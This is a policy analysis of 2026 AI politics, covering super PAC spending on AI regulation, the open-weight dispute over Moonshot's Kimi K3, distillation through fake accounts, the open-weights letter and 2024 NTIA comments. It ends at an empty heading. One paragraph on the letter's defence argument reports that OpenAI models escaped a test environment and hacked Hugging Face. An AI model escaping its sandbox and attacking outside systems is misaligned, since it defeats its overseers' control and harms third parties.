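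Leading the Future, the largest AI political group, wants light regulation and preemption, meaning national rules that override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including pledges. *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by January. They gave another $25 million between them in the spring. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the other biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the committees as backed by OpenAI, but the Brockmans gave their own money. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

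Public First is the main group on the other side. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can support friendly candidates in either party's primaries.

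Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, and planned to spend about $65 million in 2026. It concentrated on state races, starting with primaries in Texas and Illinois. This focus fits Meta's immediate problem, which was state legislation on children's safety as well as on AI.

The most expensive contest between the two networks was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th District. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

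Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one and still lost the race. But Leading the Future also got little for its money if it wanted a representative who would oppose AI regulation. Perhaps it wanted to deter state legislators from sponsoring safety bills. They now know that sponsoring one could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising, and some might decide not to, an effect that wouldn't show up in election results.

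In the general election Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive race. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either supporters or opponents of AI regulation lost. A bad night for Republicans explains those losses better than views on AI do, so Public First's description of the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" seems too strong. The votes on data centres are better evidence of public feeling, though that feeling is more about electricity bills and local building than frontier models.

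Super PACs can also make their records look better by choosing easy races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. If a group supports twenty candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning anyway, it can expect about nineteen victories without changing any result. White, in *Election results*, found that AI and crypto money achieved its goal in 80 of 88 primaries, which is impressive only if many of those races were in doubt. Money spent on a candidate who is sure to win can still buy goodwill from someone who will soon vote on AI bills.

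AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That total excludes state races, where Meta focused most of its effort. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, enough to threaten one or two more primary challenges on the scale of the one against Bores.

### Release strategy or attitude to regulation?

Release strategy does not decide who funds whom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funds the same group as the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which led an investment round in Mistral in 2023 and has spent years defending open models. Anthropic funds that group's opponent, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their best models closed.

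| | Release strategy | Frontier Model Forum | AI Alliance | Election money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mixed; strongest model closed | Joined in 2024 | Co-founder | Its own committees |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed | Co-founder | Not a member | Its president funds Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | Closed | Co-founder | Not a member | Funds Public First |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in open and closed developers | Not a member | Not a member | Its founders fund Leading the Future |

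The donors divide much more clearly by their attitude to regulation, but this is partly true by definition, because Leading the Future exists to elect people who want light regulation. It is harder to explain why two closed developers with similar products ended up on opposite sides.

The type of rule at stake partly explains this alliance. The best-known state laws, such as the RAISE Act, mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An open-weight developer can do both without withdrawing its models. A closed developer would therefore pay to comply and still face the same competitors, as under the testing-only rule in the worked example. Commercial interests alone would thus put OpenAI's president and an investor in open models on the same side of this type of law.

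Anthropic is the exception, paying millions of dollars to support rules that wouldn't remove its competitors. It may do so out of conviction, out of fear of an industry-wide accident, or because it already mostly follows the rules and complying would cost it little. A reputation for safety could also help it sell to cautious customers. But the donation is hard to explain as an attempt to get rid of open-weight rivals.

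The pro-regulation side, which has money from Anthropic, spent the most in the biggest contest between the two networks, although Leading the Future had more money overall. This contradicts the common view that one side has all the money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

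The Brockman case is weaker evidence against an open-closed split than it first appears. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI, so it would have a reason to cooperate with OpenAI's president even if every other investor in open models were fighting closed developers. The comparison also rests on very few donors, because two investors, a married couple and one company provided much of the money. The two networks were mainly fighting over preemption and state laws, so we can't infer much from their donors' choices about which side the same donors would take on a ban on publishing weights, which would harm some of them far more than others.

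Two of Andreessen Horowitz's allies have already disagreed over SB 315, Illinois's equivalent of the RAISE Act. The Revolving Door Project records that Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, publicly supported the bill, while the American Innovators Network criticised it. The journalist Ian Krietzberg took this as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz was hedging its bets. Another possible explanation is that the two groups answer to different people. Leading the Future needs positions that OpenAI's president can accept, and a company as large as OpenAI can afford to comply with a moderate safety law. The start-ups that the American Innovators Network represents would find it harder to comply.

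## The July 2026 dispute over open weights and distillation

In July 2026 American officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and AI companies that had avoided the subject had to take a public position on it. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 16 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings put K3 third, second and, for front-end coding, first. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models, but K3 was much cheaper, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights on 27 July.

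K3's price seems to have alarmed people more than any danger that testers had measured. A week after the release, the British and American government testing institutes reported that K3 was significantly less capable at hacking than other frontier models. Still, Britain's institute had recently placed the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier, and Uren considered K3 a significant advance on the models in that comparison.

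### Talk of restrictions

Officials had already tried four times in 2025 to restrict Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and separately drafted rules to use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. Security agencies considered an advisory discouraging companies from using these models. The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four plans, but some of those colleagues, such as the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 appeared.

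Listing a laboratory probably would not cut Americans off from its models when anyone can download the weights, although Axios's sources thought it effectively would. The list restricts what American companies may export to a foreign firm. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Z.AI is on the list, yet many Americans use its models. A listing would probably do more to frighten cautious companies and burden the cloud providers that deal with the laboratory. Officials also had diplomatic reasons to hold back. In June, Malay Mail (2026) reported that the administration had put off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions.

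The closed developers' requests are harder to establish. One source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies brought officials a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source named no company, and "allies" is a vague term. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but the details suggest a looser agreement than the headline does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that developers can't revoke access to published weights or update their safeguards. OpenAI's warnings were about distillation. Its spokesperson supported open models within a national framework, which OpenAI had not described, and said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that he had not taken part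 in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

### Distillation: theft or ordinary practice?

In distillation, a developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects its answers and any visible reasoning, and trains the student to produce the same text. The student acquires much of the teacher's skill without the developer repeating the expensive work behind it. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that run faster and cost less.

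Closed developers object when a competitor secretly distils their models. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer might reach in a few weeks, so most of the accounts might not have looked suspicious individually. In the same month OpenAI told a House committee in writing that DeepSeek was trying to distil American models by new and better-disguised methods.

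The case for calling this theft rests partly on deception, since the operators used false identities and resold accounts to get around rules that barred them from using the service at all. Representative Pat Harrigan made a financial argument, telling Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China could stay six to twelve months behind while spending 5 to 10% as much, and then overtake American companies when their money ran out. Amodei argues on security grounds that distillation partly defeats the American policy of keeping advanced chips out of China, because it takes much less computing than training from scratch.

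Others reply that everybody distils, and that American developers are in no position to complain about people using their work without permission. Media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work, and critics pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over pirated books. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar argument in a statement that the Georgetown think tank CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, accused Washington of a double standard, and denied that Chinese companies' success depended on distillation. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't excuse the use of 24,000 fake accounts.

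People also disagree about how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation". His opinion deserves extra weight because the opposite one would have suited his employer better. Nathan Lambert thinks that people overstate distillation's effect and that newer training methods are making it less important. In September, however, American security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. They counted billions of tokens (fragments of text) in the extracted material. Developers train frontier models on trillions, so this would be a small part of a laboratory's training data, though possibly the most useful part.

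In the week after K3's release, the White House drew a distinction that left room for both arguments. Michael Kratsios, its chief technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but that covert, industrial-scale distillation was unacceptable. He accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for the covert kind. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) observes that this distinction could let the government punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The boundary between the two categories was still vague. Few people would defend the fake accounts, but a start-up that breaks a supplier's terms by training a small model on a few thousand answers is harder to classify, because it may have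 breached a contract without stealing anything.

### The letter, claim by claim

On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to support open models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X, although *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with coordinating the letter.

Its signatories argue first that open weights increase competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. K3 is good evidence for this, since American companies were already switching to Chinese models to save money. But the savings may not last. The House committees found that the leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences required large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Amodei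 has also pointed out that open models take a lot of computing power to train and run, so they only partly prevent a few companies from dominating the industry.

The claim that open weights free customers from depending on one supplier is stronger. Customers of closed models had just seen the risk of that dependence when the June export controls kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. No government could have done that to a model that customers had already downloaded. This permanence worries safety researchers, but it also protects customers, so a rule that removed it would remove that protection too.

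The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. An incident that same month supports their argument. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards interfered because the analysis involved sending them real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran Z.AI's GLM 5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

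The House committees describe a contrary example from September and October, in which an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also cite an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from such a model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The Hugging Face case doesn't quite show that defenders need open weights, because a closed developer could give vetted security teams a less restricted version, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. But Hugging Face needed help quickly, and the model it turned to was one it could use without anyone's approval.

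Willison found the letter's passage on distillation surprising. The signatories call the practice widely used and legitimate, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. The letter doesn't define which extraction is unlawful, so a closed developer can agree with all of this and keep accusing Moonshot of theft.

The signatories also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control weights after release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights. That is defensible, but they don't discuss the many less restrictive rules available, such as tests before release or staged publication. Instead they ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This principle is sensible for a product that its maker can recall,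 but an open-weight model will already be on thousands of computers by the time anyone has demonstrated the harm.

### From 25 signatories to more than 270

Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first afternoon, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, and at that point the industry seemed to have divided into an open and a closed side.

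The division lasted about a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), dated 24 July and posted the next day, reports 32 signatories and already names OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* says that OpenAI and Google, which had originally abstained, both signed over the weekend. PPC Land's account of Amodei's reply on the Monday gives a total of 77. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, after Amazon had joined, and the August copy on Microsoft's website has more than 270 names.

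The signatories include the chipmakers and hosting companies that profit from free models, security firms such as CrowdStrike, and businesses that mainly use AI, such as Uber, Spotify and DoorDash. Of the three companies that the House committees had been questioning about their use of Chinese models, DoorDash signed, but Airbnb and the coding company Anysphere did not. The letter is about American leadership, and none of the Chinese developers whose models had caused the argument (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI) signed it.

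Signing required little of the companies because every request in the letter is addressed to the government. The signatories want policymakers to expand access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. None of them promises to publish a model, test one or pay for anything. A company that signed can also support a restriction later by arguing that it is no longer premature. Google could sign without publishing Gemini's weights, and Meta did not break any promise in the letter when it kept its strongest model closed in October.

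The pressure to sign was also growing. The first 25 signatures set those companies apart from their main rivals, which had declined to sign. After OpenAI and Google joined, a large AI developer's absence was more noticeable than its presence, and reporters were asking about it. OpenAI and Google also publish some open models, so they could sign without much embarrassment, and their signatures are poor evidence that either had changed its position.

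The letter would still make it embarrassing for OpenAI or Google to publicly ask for a general ban on open weights. Its admission about risk also constrains the open side a little, because a legislator who proposes testing open-weight models can quote Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz on why released weights need special attention.

### Anthropic's refusal

In a 27 July post for Anthropic, *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He also called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

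He argues that a ban on business use would address neither of his two worries. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression at home. Whether American businesses use Chinese models does not affect that danger, and the worst model might be one that a laboratory trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. His secondary worry is that criminals or terrorists will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks open-weight models may well be riskier than closed ones here, but people who plan such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would miss them. The ban would also protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

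Amodei asked for three other measures. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling. He also wanted it to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, because by the time a company identifies the accounts responsible, they have often taken a lot. Finally, he wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, with an exemption for the weaker models of start-ups and universities. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. He thought China might agree where biological weapons were concerned, because they threaten it too.

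Anthropic had been making some of these requests before the letter. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic was complaining of distillation and urging tighter export controls on the day of K3's release.

Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its remedy for unlawful distillation. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Against the second claim, he gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. The example is good because the letter's evidence about defence comes from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw in an afternoon.

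The signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", and that defenders need comparable models. They did not write "necessarily", so Amodei was refuting a stronger claim than theirs. In practice, they disagree about what should happen while nobody knows who is right. The signatories would let developers publish until there is evidence of harm, while Amodei would make them test their models before publishing.

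His denial is also narrow. He opposes a ban on open weights "as a category", but he does not specify in his post what should happen to a model that fails a test. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* makes a similar proposal and more explicitly suggests that governments could allow a model on the market only if it passes. If a closed and an open-weight model both turned out to be able to help with a biological weapon, the closed developer could add filters, monitor its users and retake the test. Filters wouldn't help the open-weight developer, because users can switch them off. Under such a rule, that developer could not publish the model unless it could remove the dangerous knowledge from it. Amodei did mention research by Anthropic and AE Studio into training methods that might make this possible.

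### The capture accusation

On 19 July, before the letter appeared, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He said they were "already a duopoly" in revenue from models. After Anthropic refused to sign the letter, he and others accused it of using safety to defend its business model.

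The argument resumed in August, when Amodei replied to similar criticism from the investor Gavin Baker (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed frontier companies and favoured smaller ones, through exemptions based on revenue, training costs or capability. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for approval while Chinese models did not. Kahn thought that Sacks was offering a false choice, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though restaurants have to follow many safety rules.

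The accusation is easier to judge if we separate Anthropic's requests and ask who would pay for each.

| Request | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips out of China | Small | High for Chinese developers; American ones may gain |
| Act against industrial-scale distillation | Small, since it already defends its models | High for any that rely on it |
| Test all sufficiently capable models | Testing costs and delays | The same, plus a greater risk of having to withhold a model |

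Sacks has a reasonable case on the incentives, because two of the requests would hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors while barely affecting Anthropic. Amodei's reply about small companies doesn't address this. The open-weight rivals that could take Anthropic's customers are large or well funded, and no exemption for start-ups would cover Moonshot, Alibaba or Meta. But the same table is evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, because a company that wanted to eliminate open models would not start with chip controls that leave Meta, Mistral and Nvidia free to publish theirs.

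Anthropic's refusal to sign also counts slightly in its favour. It could have signed the non-binding letter, as OpenAI and Google did, kept all three of its requests and avoided a week of bad press. A purely self-interested company would probably have done so. But Anthropic markets itself as cautious and was preparing to go public, so publicly standing on principle may have had some commercial value.

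### The employees' petition

On 28 July, the day after Amodei's post, employees of several competing laboratories published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. They feared that AI was beginning to speed up AI research while competition discouraged any single company from slowing down. Axios reported more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, and Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

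The petition was about the speed of research, so a person could support both it and the open-weights letter. Its signatures cut across the coalitions. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed it within days of the last three companies joining the open-weights letter, which Anthropic had refused to sign. A company's position on a letter is evidently a poor guide to what its researchers worry about. Publishing weights would also make the pace of research harder to control, because a government can ask a handful of companies to slow down but not everyone who has downloaded a model that is good at AI research. The petition was fairly easy to sign because it asked only for the tools to slow down.

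### What the government had done by December

The government had begun acting on distillation before K3. In a memorandum signed in April, Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them build defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require a public list of companies responsible for extraction attacks and give the president discretion to sanction them. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, closed developers can share information about attackers through the Frontier Model Forum, but they hold back because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

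In August the administration's voluntary framework for frontier models did not apply to open models once developers had released them. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. It named six companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and repeated that distillation itself was legitimate. The advisory imposed no penalties, and Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not listed any company over distillation.

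Congress concentrated on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department and extend it to derivative models, including those fine-tuned or distilled from a Chinese original. This would be hard to enforce because, as the letter's signatories had admitted, modified versions are difficult to trace. Officials had started calling distillation theft three months earlier, but the definition of a distillation attack was still unsettled. Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST define the term and write voluntary guidance on preventing such attacks.

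In October, without waiting for the definition, Anthropic restricted customers' ability to alter a conversation's history, which had been one way to extract a model's reasoning. It also introduced a new system for detecting bulk extraction. Anthropic said these changes cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, but also lost it some revenue and inconvenienced honest customers. Sacks suggested that such defences might reduce the need for the government to intervene.

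The House committees published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to "rip and replace". But they also found that the United States lacked an open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, and their first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". The open-weight coalition could easily accept that part of the report.

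The strongest measure was a Commerce Department rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips, even if the data centre is in another country. Anthropic had thus got much of what it wanted on chips and some of it on distillation. Mandatory testing, the request that would have burdened Anthropic the most, had made no progress at federal level. A critic like Sacks would have predicted roughly this outcome, but it doesn't show that Anthropic caused it, since officials had their own reasons to restrict China. The signatories of the letter had also got their main wish, as Americans could still download any open-weight model.

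The two sets of restrictions seem to be slowing Chinese developers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If the account of Z.AI's delay is right, distillation mattered more to at least one laboratory than Ball and Lambert's comments about K3 suggest. Z.AI still released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5, but Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

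## What the policy submissions show

The July 2026 letter committed its signatories to very little. Two years earlier, the US government had asked many of them more specific questions, such as whether training computation is a good measure of risk and whether anyone can regain control of published weights. Their public answers show more disagreement than the letter does.

### What an agency must do with comments

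A federal agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, let anyone comment on it, and consider the comments before issuing the final version. An agency can also ask for comments before proposing anything, but it then owes the commenters much less and may take no further action after reading their replies. The White House's 2025 request for ideas for its AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's 2024 inquiry into open weights were both early requests of this kind.

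President Biden ordered the 2024 inquiry in an executive order of October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran it. The inquiry covered "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that are good at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or could easily be modified to be. The NTIA published its questions on 26 February 2024, with a deadline of 27 March, and received 332 comments. It said it would use the replies in a report to the President. The report could only recommend action, so companies had less at stake than they would over a bill and could be vague.

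### What the companies asked for

The comments from OpenAI (2024), Microsoft (2024) and Meta (2024) are detailed enough to compare.

| Subject | OpenAI | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for extra duties | Models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create | Dangerous capabilities, such as helping with nuclear or biological weapons | No fixed line; compute is a poor measure of risk over time |
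| Testing | Assess the costliest models for catastrophic risk before release | Assess risks before release, under voluntary frameworks | Agree common standards first; no binding law yet |
| Responsibility for harm | Developers should reduce high risks before release | Shared for hosted models; falls on the user of downloaded weights | Divided between developers and users, with a focus on the final use |
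| Open weights | Should exist alongside closed models | Supported, with phased release where wide distribution adds risk | As few restrictions as possible |

OpenAI based its threshold on cost because assessments add little to the cost of training a large model but a lot to the cost of training a small one. A $2 million assessment, for example, would add less than 1% to a $300 million project but 40% to a $5 million one. OpenAI also thought that cheaper models were much less likely to cause a catastrophe, even after others modified them, so it wanted to exempt them from these assessments.

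Meta rejected the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, arguing that computing was getting cheaper and that smaller models might be just as dangerous after fine-tuning. These objections also apply to a threshold in dollars. Meta had a commercial reason to dislike either kind, because its own best models would probably have been among the first to exceed it. It cited estimates that the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion to train within a few years. Complying would have required little extra from OpenAI, which was already assessing its models under its own Preparedness Framework.

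OpenAI wanted the same assessment for open and closed models, except that developers of open models should also test what a malicious user could do by modifying the weights, including by fine-tuning them. It accepted that an open-weight developer whose model failed might have no good remedy, since users can remove filters. In that case, OpenAI suggested, society might have to prepare for the release; it did not ask for a ban. The developer could warn the operators of critical infrastructure and limit access for a time, while governments improved defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI did not say how long a developer should wait, or what should happen if the defences were never good enough.

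Microsoft was more willing than the other two to discuss mandatory controls. It thought that a model able to help with nuclear or biological weapons might be so dangerous that it would hardly matter how many people had access. Such a capability could trigger "licensing of the model or the environment running it", or export restrictions. Licensing the environment would suit a large cloud company such as Microsoft better than a researcher running models on their own computers. For nearly everything else, Microsoft preferred voluntary standards, rules for high-risk uses, and safety conditions on government purchases.

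Microsoft also pointed out that export controls could discourage developers from forbidding dangerous uses of their models. The controls don't apply to technology that its owner has published without limits on distribution. A developer that adds a licence forbidding dangerous uses might therefore bring its model under the controls, while a developer that lets users do anything would stay exempt. Microsoft asked NTIA to work with the export-control office on consistent definitions to remove this incentive.

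When NTIA asked whether anyone could regain control of weights after publication, Meta replied that it knew of no technique that determined and well-resourced people could not overcome. It argued that developers should therefore assess models carefully before release, and said it had withheld some of its own, including one that could be used to imitate voices. But it also said that closed models created "an illusion of security", because weights can leak or be stolen, and then only the developer knows enough about the model to limit the damage.

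The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarizes other companies' requests. IBM wanted the government to preserve the benefits of open innovation. Hugging Face wanted standards for best practice and safety by design, covering deployment as well as development. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, wanted duties to fall on companies that deploy models, and thought developers should be free to publish weights even for frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of sweeping claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies that wanted protection from competition.

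Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) describes the company as one of only a handful to have released both state-of-the-art closed models and open-weight ones. According to the Open Source Initiative, Google asked for a rigorous assessment of benefits and risks, which almost anybody could support. A company with both kinds of model has good reason to keep its request general.

None of the twelve companies in the Open Source Initiative's selection appears to have asked for a ban on open weights, and neither did OpenAI. The Initiative promotes open source and has Microsoft as a sponsor, so its selection may not be representative. It leaves out OpenAI, which did comment, so the absence of Anthropic and Mistral doesn't show that they didn't comment.

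### What NTIA recommended

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence about each risk, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and consider acting when a threshold was crossed.

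| Request | Who made it | What NTIA recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge open models by their marginal risk | Microsoft, Meta | The same approach |
| Leave open weights unrestricted | Meta, Databricks | No restrictions now, with the option kept open |
| Don't rely on compute to measure risk | Meta | Use it as a first step, alongside other factors |
| Assess the costliest models before release | OpenAI | Set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are published |
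| Tie duties to dangerous capabilities | Microsoft | Set indicators and thresholds for each risk |
| Rely on voluntary standards for now | Microsoft, Meta | Encourage standards, but compel audits if appropriate |

NTIA gave open-weight developers the main thing they asked for, though it did not go as far as Databricks wanted. It had some evidence from Meta's own models for the company's view on compute and model size. Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, even though only the 70B model was large enough to count as a dual-use model under the executive order.

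NTIA recommended that the government encourage audits of certain closed models, and require them where it had the authority, especially for models more capable than the best open ones. It reasoned that closed models show what open models will soon be able to do. A closed developer might therefore have to pay for an audit partly because of what an open-weight developer could publish later. NTIA also wanted some models tested before developers published their weights.

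NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. It warned that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove. By July 2026 this gap was only a few months, while NTIA had taken about nine months after the executive order to produce a report, which recommended no restrictions.

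In an appendix, NTIA gives an example of how officials might choose a response. If someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon, with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA meant this only as an illustration, but it is a sensible reminder that publishing weights is one step towards harm and may not be the easiest to block. Controls on materials would also work against people who had already downloaded the model, but would do little about cyberattacks, which need no materials.

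Much of this advice soon lost its official backing, because the next administration rescinded the executive order behind it. Open weights stayed legal, as the open-weight commenters had wanted. NTIA had also recommended monitoring so that the government would know when to reconsider allowing them.

### The same companies two years later

Meta's decision to keep its strongest model closed in October 2026 was consistent with its 2024 comment to NTIA, which said that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced". The comment mentioned business reasons as well as safety, and said that the cost of training might make it unwise to publish some models at all. Anyone who read only Meta's speeches could have missed this and taken the decision for a change of mind.

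Microsoft seems to have shifted its position further. In 2024 it was willing to discuss licensing models based on their capabilities. The July 2026 letter it signed would tie protections to demonstrated harms. Testers can find a dangerous capability before anyone has used it, so the earlier position would allow the government to act sooner. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Microsoft had raised licensing only as a possibility and a letter with hundreds of signatories is bound to be a compromise.

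OpenAI supported both open-weight and closed releases in 2024 and again in 2026. Its spokesperson also mentioned a national framework in 2026. Judging by the 2024 comment, that framework might include compulsory or voluntary assessments for the most expensive models and tests of modified versions, with no such duties for small developers.

Andreessen Horowitz had the most consistent message. David Sacks's July 2026 accusation of regulatory capture closely resembles what the firm had told NTIA. The firm had already invested in Mistral when it commented, so taking this position early doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

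### What commenters cite

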